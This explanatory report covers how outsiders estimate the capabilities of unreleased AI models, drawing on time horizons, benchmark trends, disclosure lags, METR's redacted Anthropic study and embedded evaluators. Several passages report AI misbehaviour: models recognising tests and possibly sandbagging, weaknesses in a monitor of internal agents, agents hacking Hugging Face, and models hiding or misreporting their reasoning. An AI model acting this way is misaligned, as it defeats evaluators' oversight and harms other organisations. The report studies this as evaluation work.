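Estimates of capability from real work are lower than those from benchmarks. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration*. That implies a 50% horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. The figures differ partly because METR times skilled people who are new to the code, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own projects well.

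At 80% success the difference is much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which makes benchmark-based estimates 33 and 41 times too long. Real tasks are often ambiguous or depend on other people's work, and an agent can fail for reasons that have little to do with the task's length. The length of a benchmark horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much AI speeds up a company's research, but changes in it are still useful to outsiders, since OpenAI's agents also improved quickly on real tasks.

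### From the public frontier to the hidden one

A trend line through public models can give a rough idea of what companies have not released. Suppose the best public model has a horizon of 27 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months. With the AI Futures Project's guess of three to nine months for the disclosure lag, the best internal model would have a horizon of

27 × 2^(3/3.6) ≈ 48 hours to 27 × 2^(9/3.6) ≈ 153 hours

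or between one and four working weeks. On the ECI, with the frontier rising at its long-run rate of about 14 points a year, the same wait would put the best internal model roughly 4 to 10 points ahead of the best public one. Most of the width of these ranges comes from not knowing the disclosure lag, which better benchmarks would do nothing to fix.

Analysts also use ECI scores to estimate METR time horizons, since METR tests some models late and skips others. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. The writer Benjamin Todd applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, and estimated that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates combine errors in the scores with errors in the conversion, and AECI and ECI scores are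 not directly comparable.

Extrapolation assumes that companies wait about as long before releasing a model as they used to. If the wait stays at six months, the public trend has the right slope but runs six months late. If a company cuts the wait from six months to three over a year, the public sees fifteen months of progress in twelve, and the trend looks 25% too steep. If the company instead lengthens the wait from three months to six, the public sees nine months of progress in twelve, and progress seems to have slowed. Public trends are therefore most misleading when a company has just begun to hold more back. There is already some sign of this problem. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's acceleration is much harder to see without the scores of its internal models.

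The pace also has to continue. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that it probably would not. Companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their training compute, and once it took up a sizeable share, they could no longer multiply it so easily. The essay predicted that doubling times would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, but noted that AI might speed up research enough to prevent this. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown so far.

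Even a forecaster who uses the trend carefully can quickly lose confidence in it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. By March, after one new model had scored 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called forecasts like this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November METR measured a horizon of 27 hours, close to the original forecast, though it used different tasks.

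A trend line predicts the frontier as a whole better than it predicts one company's position. It cannot show a sudden jump, such as one caused by an unusually effective new training method, until someone releases a model that uses the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposes using the index to detect rapid accelerations, but outsiders with only public scores could detect them only after the disclosure lag.

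### How far behind open-weight models are

The abilities of the best closed models, whose weights stay on company servers, are no longer exclusive once someone publishes the weights of an equally good model. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models had been behind the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. By the five-point rule of thumb, 8 points would mean about a threefold difference in the 80% time horizon.

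For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, scored 6 points higher than Kimi K2.6.

The two averages together imply a speed for the frontier. On a graph of scores against time, the four months are the horizontal distance between the closed and open-weight lines, and the 8 points are the vertical distance. If the closed frontier rises 8 points in four months, it is rising at

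8 points ÷ 4 months × 12 = 24 points a year

The averages show the frontier gaining 8 points in four months, which would have taken almost seven months at the long-run rate of 14 points a year. Taken at face value, they mean that the frontier was moving about 70% faster than usual.

The individual scores make this less convincing. OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from 150 with GPT-5 to 158 with GPT-5.5, or about 12 points a year. The figures for Kimi K2.6 imply about 14 points a year. One or two releases can shift averages taken over a few months. The uncertainty is also large, since Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap it is meant to help measure. METR's falling doubling time is better evidence that progress has accelerated.

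The lag also depends on which tests are used. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long open-weight models took to match scores first reached by closed models. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, came out in September 2024, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 matched it on several tests 4.3 months later. On the nine benchmarks with public questions, the lag in 2026 was four to six months, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate. On the eight with private questions, it was eight to ten months, so the public benchmarks understated the lag by almost half.

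The likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily on material that resembles the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. But some of the difference may come from the testing itself. Testers often run open-weight models through other hosting companies to keep private questions away from the developers, and these companies' versions sometimes work slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to questions from one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped the closed models. Even so, a lag closer to nine months than four seems more plausible for general ability. At 14 points a year, nine months would be a gap of 10 or 11 points.

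A disclosure lag of three to nine months and an open-weight lag of four to ten months together put a rough limit on how long a technical lead stays exclusive. Anyone could download a comparable model seven to nineteen months after the capability first existed, and rival companies with closed models would usually match the capability sooner. Even nineteen months is well short of GCHQ's lead of about three years or more in cryptography.

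The limit is less certain for a model that a company never releases, because competitors can't learn from it as they do from a public one. They can train their own models on a public model's answers, a practice called distillation, and even without doing so they learn from its release what is possible. The lag also measures only the leads that open-weight developers have already closed, and some of today's leads may last longer.

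### Where the measurements fail

A horizon estimate needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026 METR was running short of tasks the best models failed. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that February, it estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Its longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and it had few of them. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

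METR had the same difficulty with Claude Mythos. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, a length for which METR had more tasks. If its success rate fell with length as in the example above, with a β of 0.6, its 50% horizon would have been about 20 hours. That is close to the length of the longest tasks in the set, so METR could say with some confidence that Mythos was very capable, but had little basis for an upper limit. The test could not have shown, for example, whether the model could do a working week's worth of programming. The upper limit often matters most for a capability threshold, because a company or regulator needs evidence that a model is not yet dangerous.

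The harder tasks METR introduced by November help, but each extension costs more than the last. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off work to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, assuming specialists who charge more than $300 an hour.

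Ordinary benchmarks fail differently, because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge released in 2020, GPT-3 scored 44% that year and GPT-4 scored 86% three years later. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much higher. An outsider with only MMLU scores would conclude that progress had stopped in 2024.

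Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, usually because someone has posted them online. The model may then repeat an answer instead of working it out, and its score will overstate its ability. Keeping the questions private reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a tester has to send them to a company's servers to test a closed model.

A newer problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. This matters most for tests of behaviour, since a model might act well only when it recognises a test. It could also affect estimates of ability if a model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The same review raises that possibility because scores on one group of biology tests fell slightly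 with the new model. A small drop could easily have another cause, but an outsider who sees only the scores has no good way to tell.

Leaked test questions make a model look more capable than it is, while saturated benchmarks, sandbagging and outside testers' limited compute make it look less capable. For anyone worried about hidden abilities, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

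### Adverts, papers and anonymous models

Companies can also reveal their plans outside their products, for example in job adverts, which have to describe the work to attract the right people. In September 2023 Microsoft advertised for someone to lead a programme on small nuclear reactors to power its data centres, including those for AI. A year later it agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The advert was a good early sign of how much power Microsoft expected to need, but not of what its models could do.

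A fall in publications can show which research a company considers valuable. Flerov drew a similar inference in 1942 from the absence of papers on fission. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Outsiders could infer that these papers would be out of date when they appeared, but not what the unpublished ones contained. Without the newspaper's sources, they might have mistaken the change for an ordinary dip in publications.

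Anonymous models on public leaderboards are more informative, because people can use them. Companies sometimes test models before launch under invented names on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there in late April 2024, and users soon noticed that it was about as good as the best models on sale. Two more with similar names followed in early May. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, and one of its researchers confirmed that one of the two May models had been a version of GPT-4o. The public could try that version about a week before the launch, but only because OpenAI wanted people to vote on it.

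## Unreleased models and what evaluators inside the companies can report

Companies choose which models to sell or enter on a leaderboard, so public tests don't cover the ones they withhold. Outsiders learn about unreleased models mainly from evaluators the companies let in, and occasionally from something such a model has done. METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the most detailed inside account so far.

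### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it soon.

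Anthropic showed METR a great deal. METR's list, which thezvi reproduces, includes benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and of the efficiency of training methods, headcount, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics, which were fixed in advance and excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic turned down a few requests for information.

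Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. They could question the people who had produced the scores but could not rerun the tests.

METR found that Anthropic's scores on the main measure, Anthropic's own index (the AECI), had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The rate rose from about 15.5 points a year to about 29.5. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's simpler summary that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

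The figure includes scores from three unreleased models. Training ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4, according to the Indian Express.

In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and a later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR said its own estimate was higher because it included newer models that were not yet public, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

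The internal models also made a lasting acceleration look more plausible than a one-off jump, Brinsa reports. METR had three of them, all later than Mythos. Someone who looked only at public models, thezvi concedes, could have argued that Mythos was a single leap and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. A leap and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart at first. Over the next three months, a company moving at Anthropic's old pace would gain about 4 points, and one moving 1.9 times as fast would gain about 7. Uncertainty in a model's score can easily hide a difference of 3 points.

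The estimate is still much less certain than the interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is just a correction.

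METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Not everyone on the team agreed. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can grade.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic has argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out requires direct evidence from inside the companies. METR had that evidence and still found the question hard to answer.

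METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Epoch AI had found signs of acceleration across the industry by April 2026 and attributed them to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models can speed up progress on benchmarks even if AI doesn't help with the research.

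Anthropic's employees reported much larger speedups in informal polls on the company's Slack, where they voted with emoji on how much faster AI made their own work. In October, the average for the best internal model was about 12 times, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these votes as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because one person's speedup is different from the whole company's.

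A simple formula shows how both figures could be right. If researchers originally spent a share w of a project waiting for chips to finish, and AI makes the rest of their work s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

With w at one half, the project goes about 1.7 times faster when s is 6 and only about 1.8 times faster when s is 12, so doubling everyone's personal speed would barely help. The value of one half is only an illustration, but work on large models involves a lot of waiting. AI can also help in ways the formula misses. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more of them.

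Employees may also misjudge their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier figure of a fourfold increase. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic would gladly give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay argues that this is very unlikely. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI tools of early 2026, the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR doubted even that.

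In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had advised the company to survey more people, reword the questions and offer more finely graded answer options. The October figure still came from informal polls. The benchmark trend is better evidence than those polls. Most of what METR could publish about causes is based on interviews and its own judgement.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

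METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public, and removed most of the key evidence. METR could disclose only that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

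METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is among its most important conclusions for forecasting, but it is almost impossible for readers to check. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and readers cannot see why. METR accepted that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

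McCandlish, who defended the redactions, is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and so shares the final say on its risk assessments. He argued on safety grounds that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method or a bottleneck that Anthropic has found a way around, but a weaker one for hiding the size of the acceleration. Yet the redactions also limited how precisely METR could report the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

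Even with the redactions, METR corrected something Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two, as Brinsa recounts. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also wrote that an overall figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its review of the risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low.

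The correction appeared almost four months after the date of those models. At 29.5 AECI points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 9 points in that time. News of the newest models came out faster. METR published a week after its access ended, and at most about nine weeks after Model 4 finished training.

Readers have some grounds for trusting METR's judgement. It takes no payment for this work, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, and METR did so mostly to analyse data. It has also disagreed with Anthropic before. In its May review, METR said that the evidence in Anthropic's report would not by itself have persuaded it that the risk from automated research was very low.

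But METR also depends on the companies' goodwill, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Outsiders will learn part of the answer when Anthropic releases models as good as these three and anyone can test them.

### Access on whose terms

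Companies have given evaluators several kinds of access, with different rights. METR had weaker rights in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, than in the later Anthropic study. The report explains that any company could have withdrawn partway through, for any reason. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Unlike readers of the Anthropic study, who know where the gaps are, readers of this report therefore can't tell how much is missing.

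Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with staff-like access to internal models and data. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had such access, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. McCandlish said this arrangement was separate from the study published in November, which had begun well before it (ETV Bharat reproduces the statement). OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

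| Arrangement | What evaluators could see | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company report, February–March 2026 | Internal models | Withdraw, redact or anonymise, often without readers knowing |
| METR's study of Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Records and staff, but not the unreleased models | Redact anything non-public, though METR could say so |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Much of what employees see | Require narrow redactions |
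| Four assessors embedded at OpenAI, from November 2026 | What falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

On paper, Anthropic's embedded evaluators have the strongest position, since "narrow" redactions should remove less than the autumn study lost, though how much less depends on how Anthropic interprets "narrow". OpenAI has let in more organisations, so a problem is less likely to go unnoticed because one friendly evaluator missed it. But each organisation works within its own scope, and none of them may see the whole programme. Delays also matter more when models improve quickly. If an internal model is only two months ahead of the public one, a report that OpenAI holds up for a month gives half as much warning.

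A company can also change what evaluators look at. Midway through the autumn study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so the public learned only that the check was left unfinished.

OpenAI has also allowed a shorter and more limited inspection. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses in the system as it stood up to 21 July. METR's *Updates* dates the result to 22 October 2026, so outsiders learned of the weaknesses three months later. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

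Each evaluator with inside access can also leak secrets. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems methodically. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company might cite such incidents to argue for sharing less.

### How far ahead the internal models are

The internal-public gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and its best public one, measured in ability or in months. Brinton puts the average gap at Anthropic at about 5 AECI points. To turn this into months, divide it by the speed at which the frontier is moving:

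5 points ÷ 15.5 points a year × 12 ≈ 4 months

5 points ÷ 29.5 points a year × 12 ≈ 2 months

The gap between the models equals four months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace, or two months at its recent, faster pace.

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made the guess of three to nine months. His guess looks much larger than Brinton's figure once both are in the same units.

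| Estimate | At 15.5 points a year | At 29.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Brinton: 5 points | 4 months | 2 months |
| AI Futures Project, low end: 3 months | 4 points | 7 points |
| AI Futures Project, high end: 9 months | 12 points | 22 points |

Brinton's average falls within Kokotajlo's range at the earlier pace but below it at the recent pace, because a company that still waited nine months would now be holding back nearly twice as much ability as before. The two estimates also measure slightly different things, since Kokotajlo was guessing how long companies take to announce a capability, which they can do without releasing the model.

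The time between the end of training and release has varied widely. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Mythos had a limited release in April, about two months after its training ended, and a general release in June, about four months after. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November, may have been one of METR's three models, but outsiders can't tell which because METR used codenames. If it was one of them, it came out between about one week and a little over four months after its training ended.

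The estimate also depends on its starting point. METR's timeline dates an unreleased model from when most of Anthropic's staff could use it, which may be well after training ended. Starting from the end of training will give a longer estimate, as will starting from when a half-trained model first showed a new ability.

The gap also changes from week to week, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, each 10 points better than the last, and releases it two months later. The gap is zero for the two months after each release, when the public has the best model, and 10 points for the next two. The average is 5, though the gap is never 5. If Anthropic works this way, the worst-case gap is closer to twice Brinton's figure.

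Measuring unreleased models' lead over public ones in months is more useful to a regulator who needs time to prepare, while measuring it in points better shows how far tests of public models understate the capabilities of unreleased ones. By the rule of thumb for Epoch AI's own index, a model with a 5-point lead could handle tasks about twice as long at the same 80% success rate, though the rule may not apply exactly to the AECI.

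Even if unreleased models were no more capable than released ones, companies would still have far more compute than ordinary users. Wildeford, in a post quoted by thezvi, estimates that they have roughly 10,000 times as much. The estimate is loose, but comparing the models' scores on the same tests would not capture this difference.

### What comes out without an evaluator

Companies often publicise an unreleased model's achievements, especially in mathematics. When OpenAI announced its gold-medal result in July 2025, it also said it would not release a model of that ability for several months. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced using an unreleased research version of Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. According to the Axios report *AI employees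 sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an unreleased OpenAI model has helped to produce hundreds of other proofs.

Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it, which makes proofs more trustworthy than a company's test scores. A difficult proof establishes a minimum for what the model can do, but it is much weaker evidence of the gap between internal and public models. A company publishes its successes and rarely mentions how many problems the model failed to solve, how much compute it used, or how much a skilled mathematician guided it. If Wildeford is roughly right about compute, a public model with the same resources might have found some of the same proofs. Outsiders could test this by giving a public model the same problem, but only if the published solution was not in its training data.

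Mathematical results are also not direct evidence of a model's other skills. Nobody could tell from the Riemann proof, for example, how good the same model was at breaking into computers.

In April 2026, Anthropic first offered Mythos only to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic wanted them to be able to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It published a long system card at the same time. Draft documents leaked in March had already revealed some information about the model, but the card was far more detailed. METR also tested the model and estimated that it could handle tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

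The public could read about Mythos's abilities roughly two months before ordinary customers could use it. Independent researchers outside the chosen partners still could not check the reported figures. A restricted release shortens the disclosure lag without closing the internal-public gap, so the lag and the gap need separate estimates.

In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading open-weight models. Mills attributes the intrusion to unreleased models, and the incident brought such models to public attention. On 26 August METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate a month later.

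When a model damages another organisation's systems, its developer no longer controls all the evidence. The victim has its own records and its own reasons to speak, and legislators may take an interest. But outsiders get this evidence only after something has gone wrong. A dangerous model that its developer contained well would produce none, so a year without such incidents would not show that companies had nothing more powerful.

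Employees are the remaining source of information about unreleased models. On 24 November Mills reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it, which would hinder evaluators who rely on reading it.

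So many sources make it very likely that the debate is real, but they are weaker evidence for the size of the gap. Mills gives no test scores, the sources are anonymous, and people who fear a release have some reason to stress how powerful the models are. "Far more powerful" also sounds like more than an average lead of 5 points. The two could still be compatible. The sources may have had newer models in mind than METR did, described the gap at its widest, or noticed abilities that no longer show up on nearly saturated benchmarks. An outsider can't tell from the article which of these explanations is right.

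The report does show how much staff will say when they are worried. More than two dozen people talked to one reporter about the companies' most sensitive work, and the resulting account described the models' abilities and risks in general terms but not the methods behind them. It seems much harder to keep the press from learning that a model exists and roughly how strong it is than from learning how it works.

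### Whether the gap will widen

Accelerating progress tends to widen the gap in ability between unreleased and released models, even if no one decides to hold anything back. If Anthropic needs two months to test and prepare each model, that delay used to produce a gap of about 2.6 AECI points and now produces one of about 4.9.

Safety concerns may also delay releases. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could do so. A company may also benefit more from having its own researchers use its best model than from selling access to it. If AI accounts for most of Anthropic's speed-up, the chips it uses to serve customers could instead be helping to build its next model.

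Companies also have a financial reason to release their best models. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, against three- or fourfold for OpenAI. That revenue helps pay for compute, and a company that kept its best models to itself would risk losing it to a competitor only a few months behind. Once a rival sells an equally good model, the company also has much less reason to withhold its own. A slowdown in training also narrows the gap between internal and released models, because releases can catch up. Anthropic's decision to delay its next pre-training run until January should have that effect, if only for a while.

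Competition will probably keep the gap to months at the leading companies, unless rules or agreements change their incentives, while the difference in ability within those months grows. The main threat to this forecast is the possibility, raised by Mills, that companies could build products for business, science and mathematics on their best models without giving customers general access to the models themselves. They would then earn money from models that outsiders could not properly test, and would have little financial reason to release them.

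Keeping a model internal would not make it safe, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios and as the Hugging Face incident had already shown. It would also deprive evaluators of evidence. When METR agreed in May that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research, it relied partly on the absence of reports that the model had automated any key area of the work during its months on sale. The absence of such reports would be very weak evidence about a model that only a company's own staff can use.

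## What a military can keep secret when companies build the models

People outside a company sometimes use its unreleased models. In April 2026, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public, the National Security Agency was already using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). More than 40 companies and other organisations also had access, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers, did not. Anthropic had still built the model, and its staff had used it first. A military that had trained a better general model than any company would be keeping a much bigger secret than its use of a company's unreleased model.

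### Could a military be ahead of the companies?

Training a frontier model takes money, chips and researchers, and companies have most of all three. By *Fortune*'s figures from October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year, much of it on AI data centres. The Pentagon requested about $179 billion for research, development and testing in the 2026 fiscal year, and that money has to cover aircraft, ships, missiles and satellites as well as software. Federal funding for AI research has levelled off at around $3.3 billion a year, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*.

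These figures measure different things. The companies are buying chips and buildings partly to serve customers, and a published research budget would leave out a secret programme anyway. However, the American government does publish its total intelligence spending, which was about $106 billion in fiscal year 2024. An AI data centre that draws a gigawatt costs very roughly $40 billion, more than a third of that total, though an agency could spread the cost over several years. A site a tenth of the size would be much easier to hide in the budget.

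The government's known computers are also small by the companies' standards. The table compares two of them with SpaceX's Colossus 2, assuming as before that the chips run at 40% of their rated speed for 90 days.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Venado, Los Alamos | about 2,600 | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| El Capitan, Livermore | about 44,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,112,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

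Venado could not quite reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. El Capitan could pass it easily, but only if the Livermore laboratory stopped using the machine to simulate nuclear weapons. Even then, Colossus 2 would do about 25 times as much computation. A secret computer would not appear in the table. One could exist, since up to roughly a million H100-equivalents have no identified owner, but a site big enough to compete with Colossus 2 would be hard to hide from satellites, even on a military base.

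The government also behaves like a customer. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic (Sullivan 2026, *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*). On 27 February 2026 it labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company limited military use of its models. It also barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic, which sued. Less than two months later the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. The NSA would have had little reason to do that if it had an equally good model of its own, although it might still have wanted to study a model that foreign spies could steal.

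Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told a reporter that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here" (Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*). Hagberg might not know about a secret programme elsewhere, but it would probably try to recruit people like Hagberg.

The main historical argument on the other side is that intelligence agencies were once years ahead in cryptography, and an agency could again discover something the companies have missed. Cryptography needed only a few mathematicians, however, while a new way of training AI still has to run on chips. To match Colossus 2 with El Capitan, an agency would need methods about 25 times as efficient as the companies'. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, that is a lead of

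log₂ 25 × 8 ≈ 37 months

or about three years. GCHQ had a lead of that length over a handful of academics. An agency would have to keep its lead over thousands of well-paid researchers whose own best models now help with the work.

A secret American lead in general models therefore looks unlikely, though outsiders cannot rule it out. A narrower lead is more plausible. An agency could adapt a commercial model using intercepted messages or weapons data that no company has, and the adapted model might be better at one task than anything on sale.

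Outsiders know less about China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, proposed in 2024 that the government keep a permanent archive of Chinese web pages, because useful material kept disappearing. In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the USCC presumed that China was probably concealing the location and status of its most advanced work on quantum computers. China's shortage of chips makes it less likely that it is also hiding its most advanced work on AI. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, Chinese companies have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total, roughly as many as Colossus 2 alone. A Chinese military project could take a large share of those and still have far less compute than the leading American companies.

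### Taking over a company's model

A state could get the best model more cheaply by taking one from a company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president require American companies to put government orders first. According to press reports in February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic during their dispute.

A government that obtained a company's best internal model would be ahead of the public, but not of the company's own staff. Based on Anthropic's average delay before public release, the lead would be two to four months. The government could extend it by forbidding the company to release the model, but only until a rival released something as good. To stay ahead for a year or more, it would probably need control of all the leading American companies, and even then foreign developers of open-weight models would be catching up.

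A full takeover would be hard to hide. Customers would notice if products stopped improving, and staff would talk about new rules or colleagues who had moved to classified work. Outsiders might learn less than usual from the company's accounts, because American securities law lets the head of a national security agency excuse a company, in writing, from some bookkeeping duties to protect secret work. A partial takeover would leave fewer signs. The company could keep selling slightly weaker models while the government used the best one, which from outside would look much like the ordinary gap between internal and public models.

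### How a model gets onto a classified network

The best-documented transfer of a commercial model to a classified network so far is OpenAI's to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025 the laboratory announced that its Venado supercomputer would run OpenAI's models on a classified network, and that the two other American nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, would share the machine. In May, OpenAI's representatives arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, one of the company's reasoning models. Staff installed the weights on Venado, which has no connection to the internet.

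According to Vox, scientists first used o3 for many kinds of research, and demand was immediately overwhelming. That August the laboratory moved Venado to the classified network so that staff could use the model for weapons work, which cut off several unclassified projects. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says the intended uses include studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Scientists type questions at their desks, much as they would with ChatGPT. They can also draw on data from more than a thousand American nuclear tests, the last of them in 1992.

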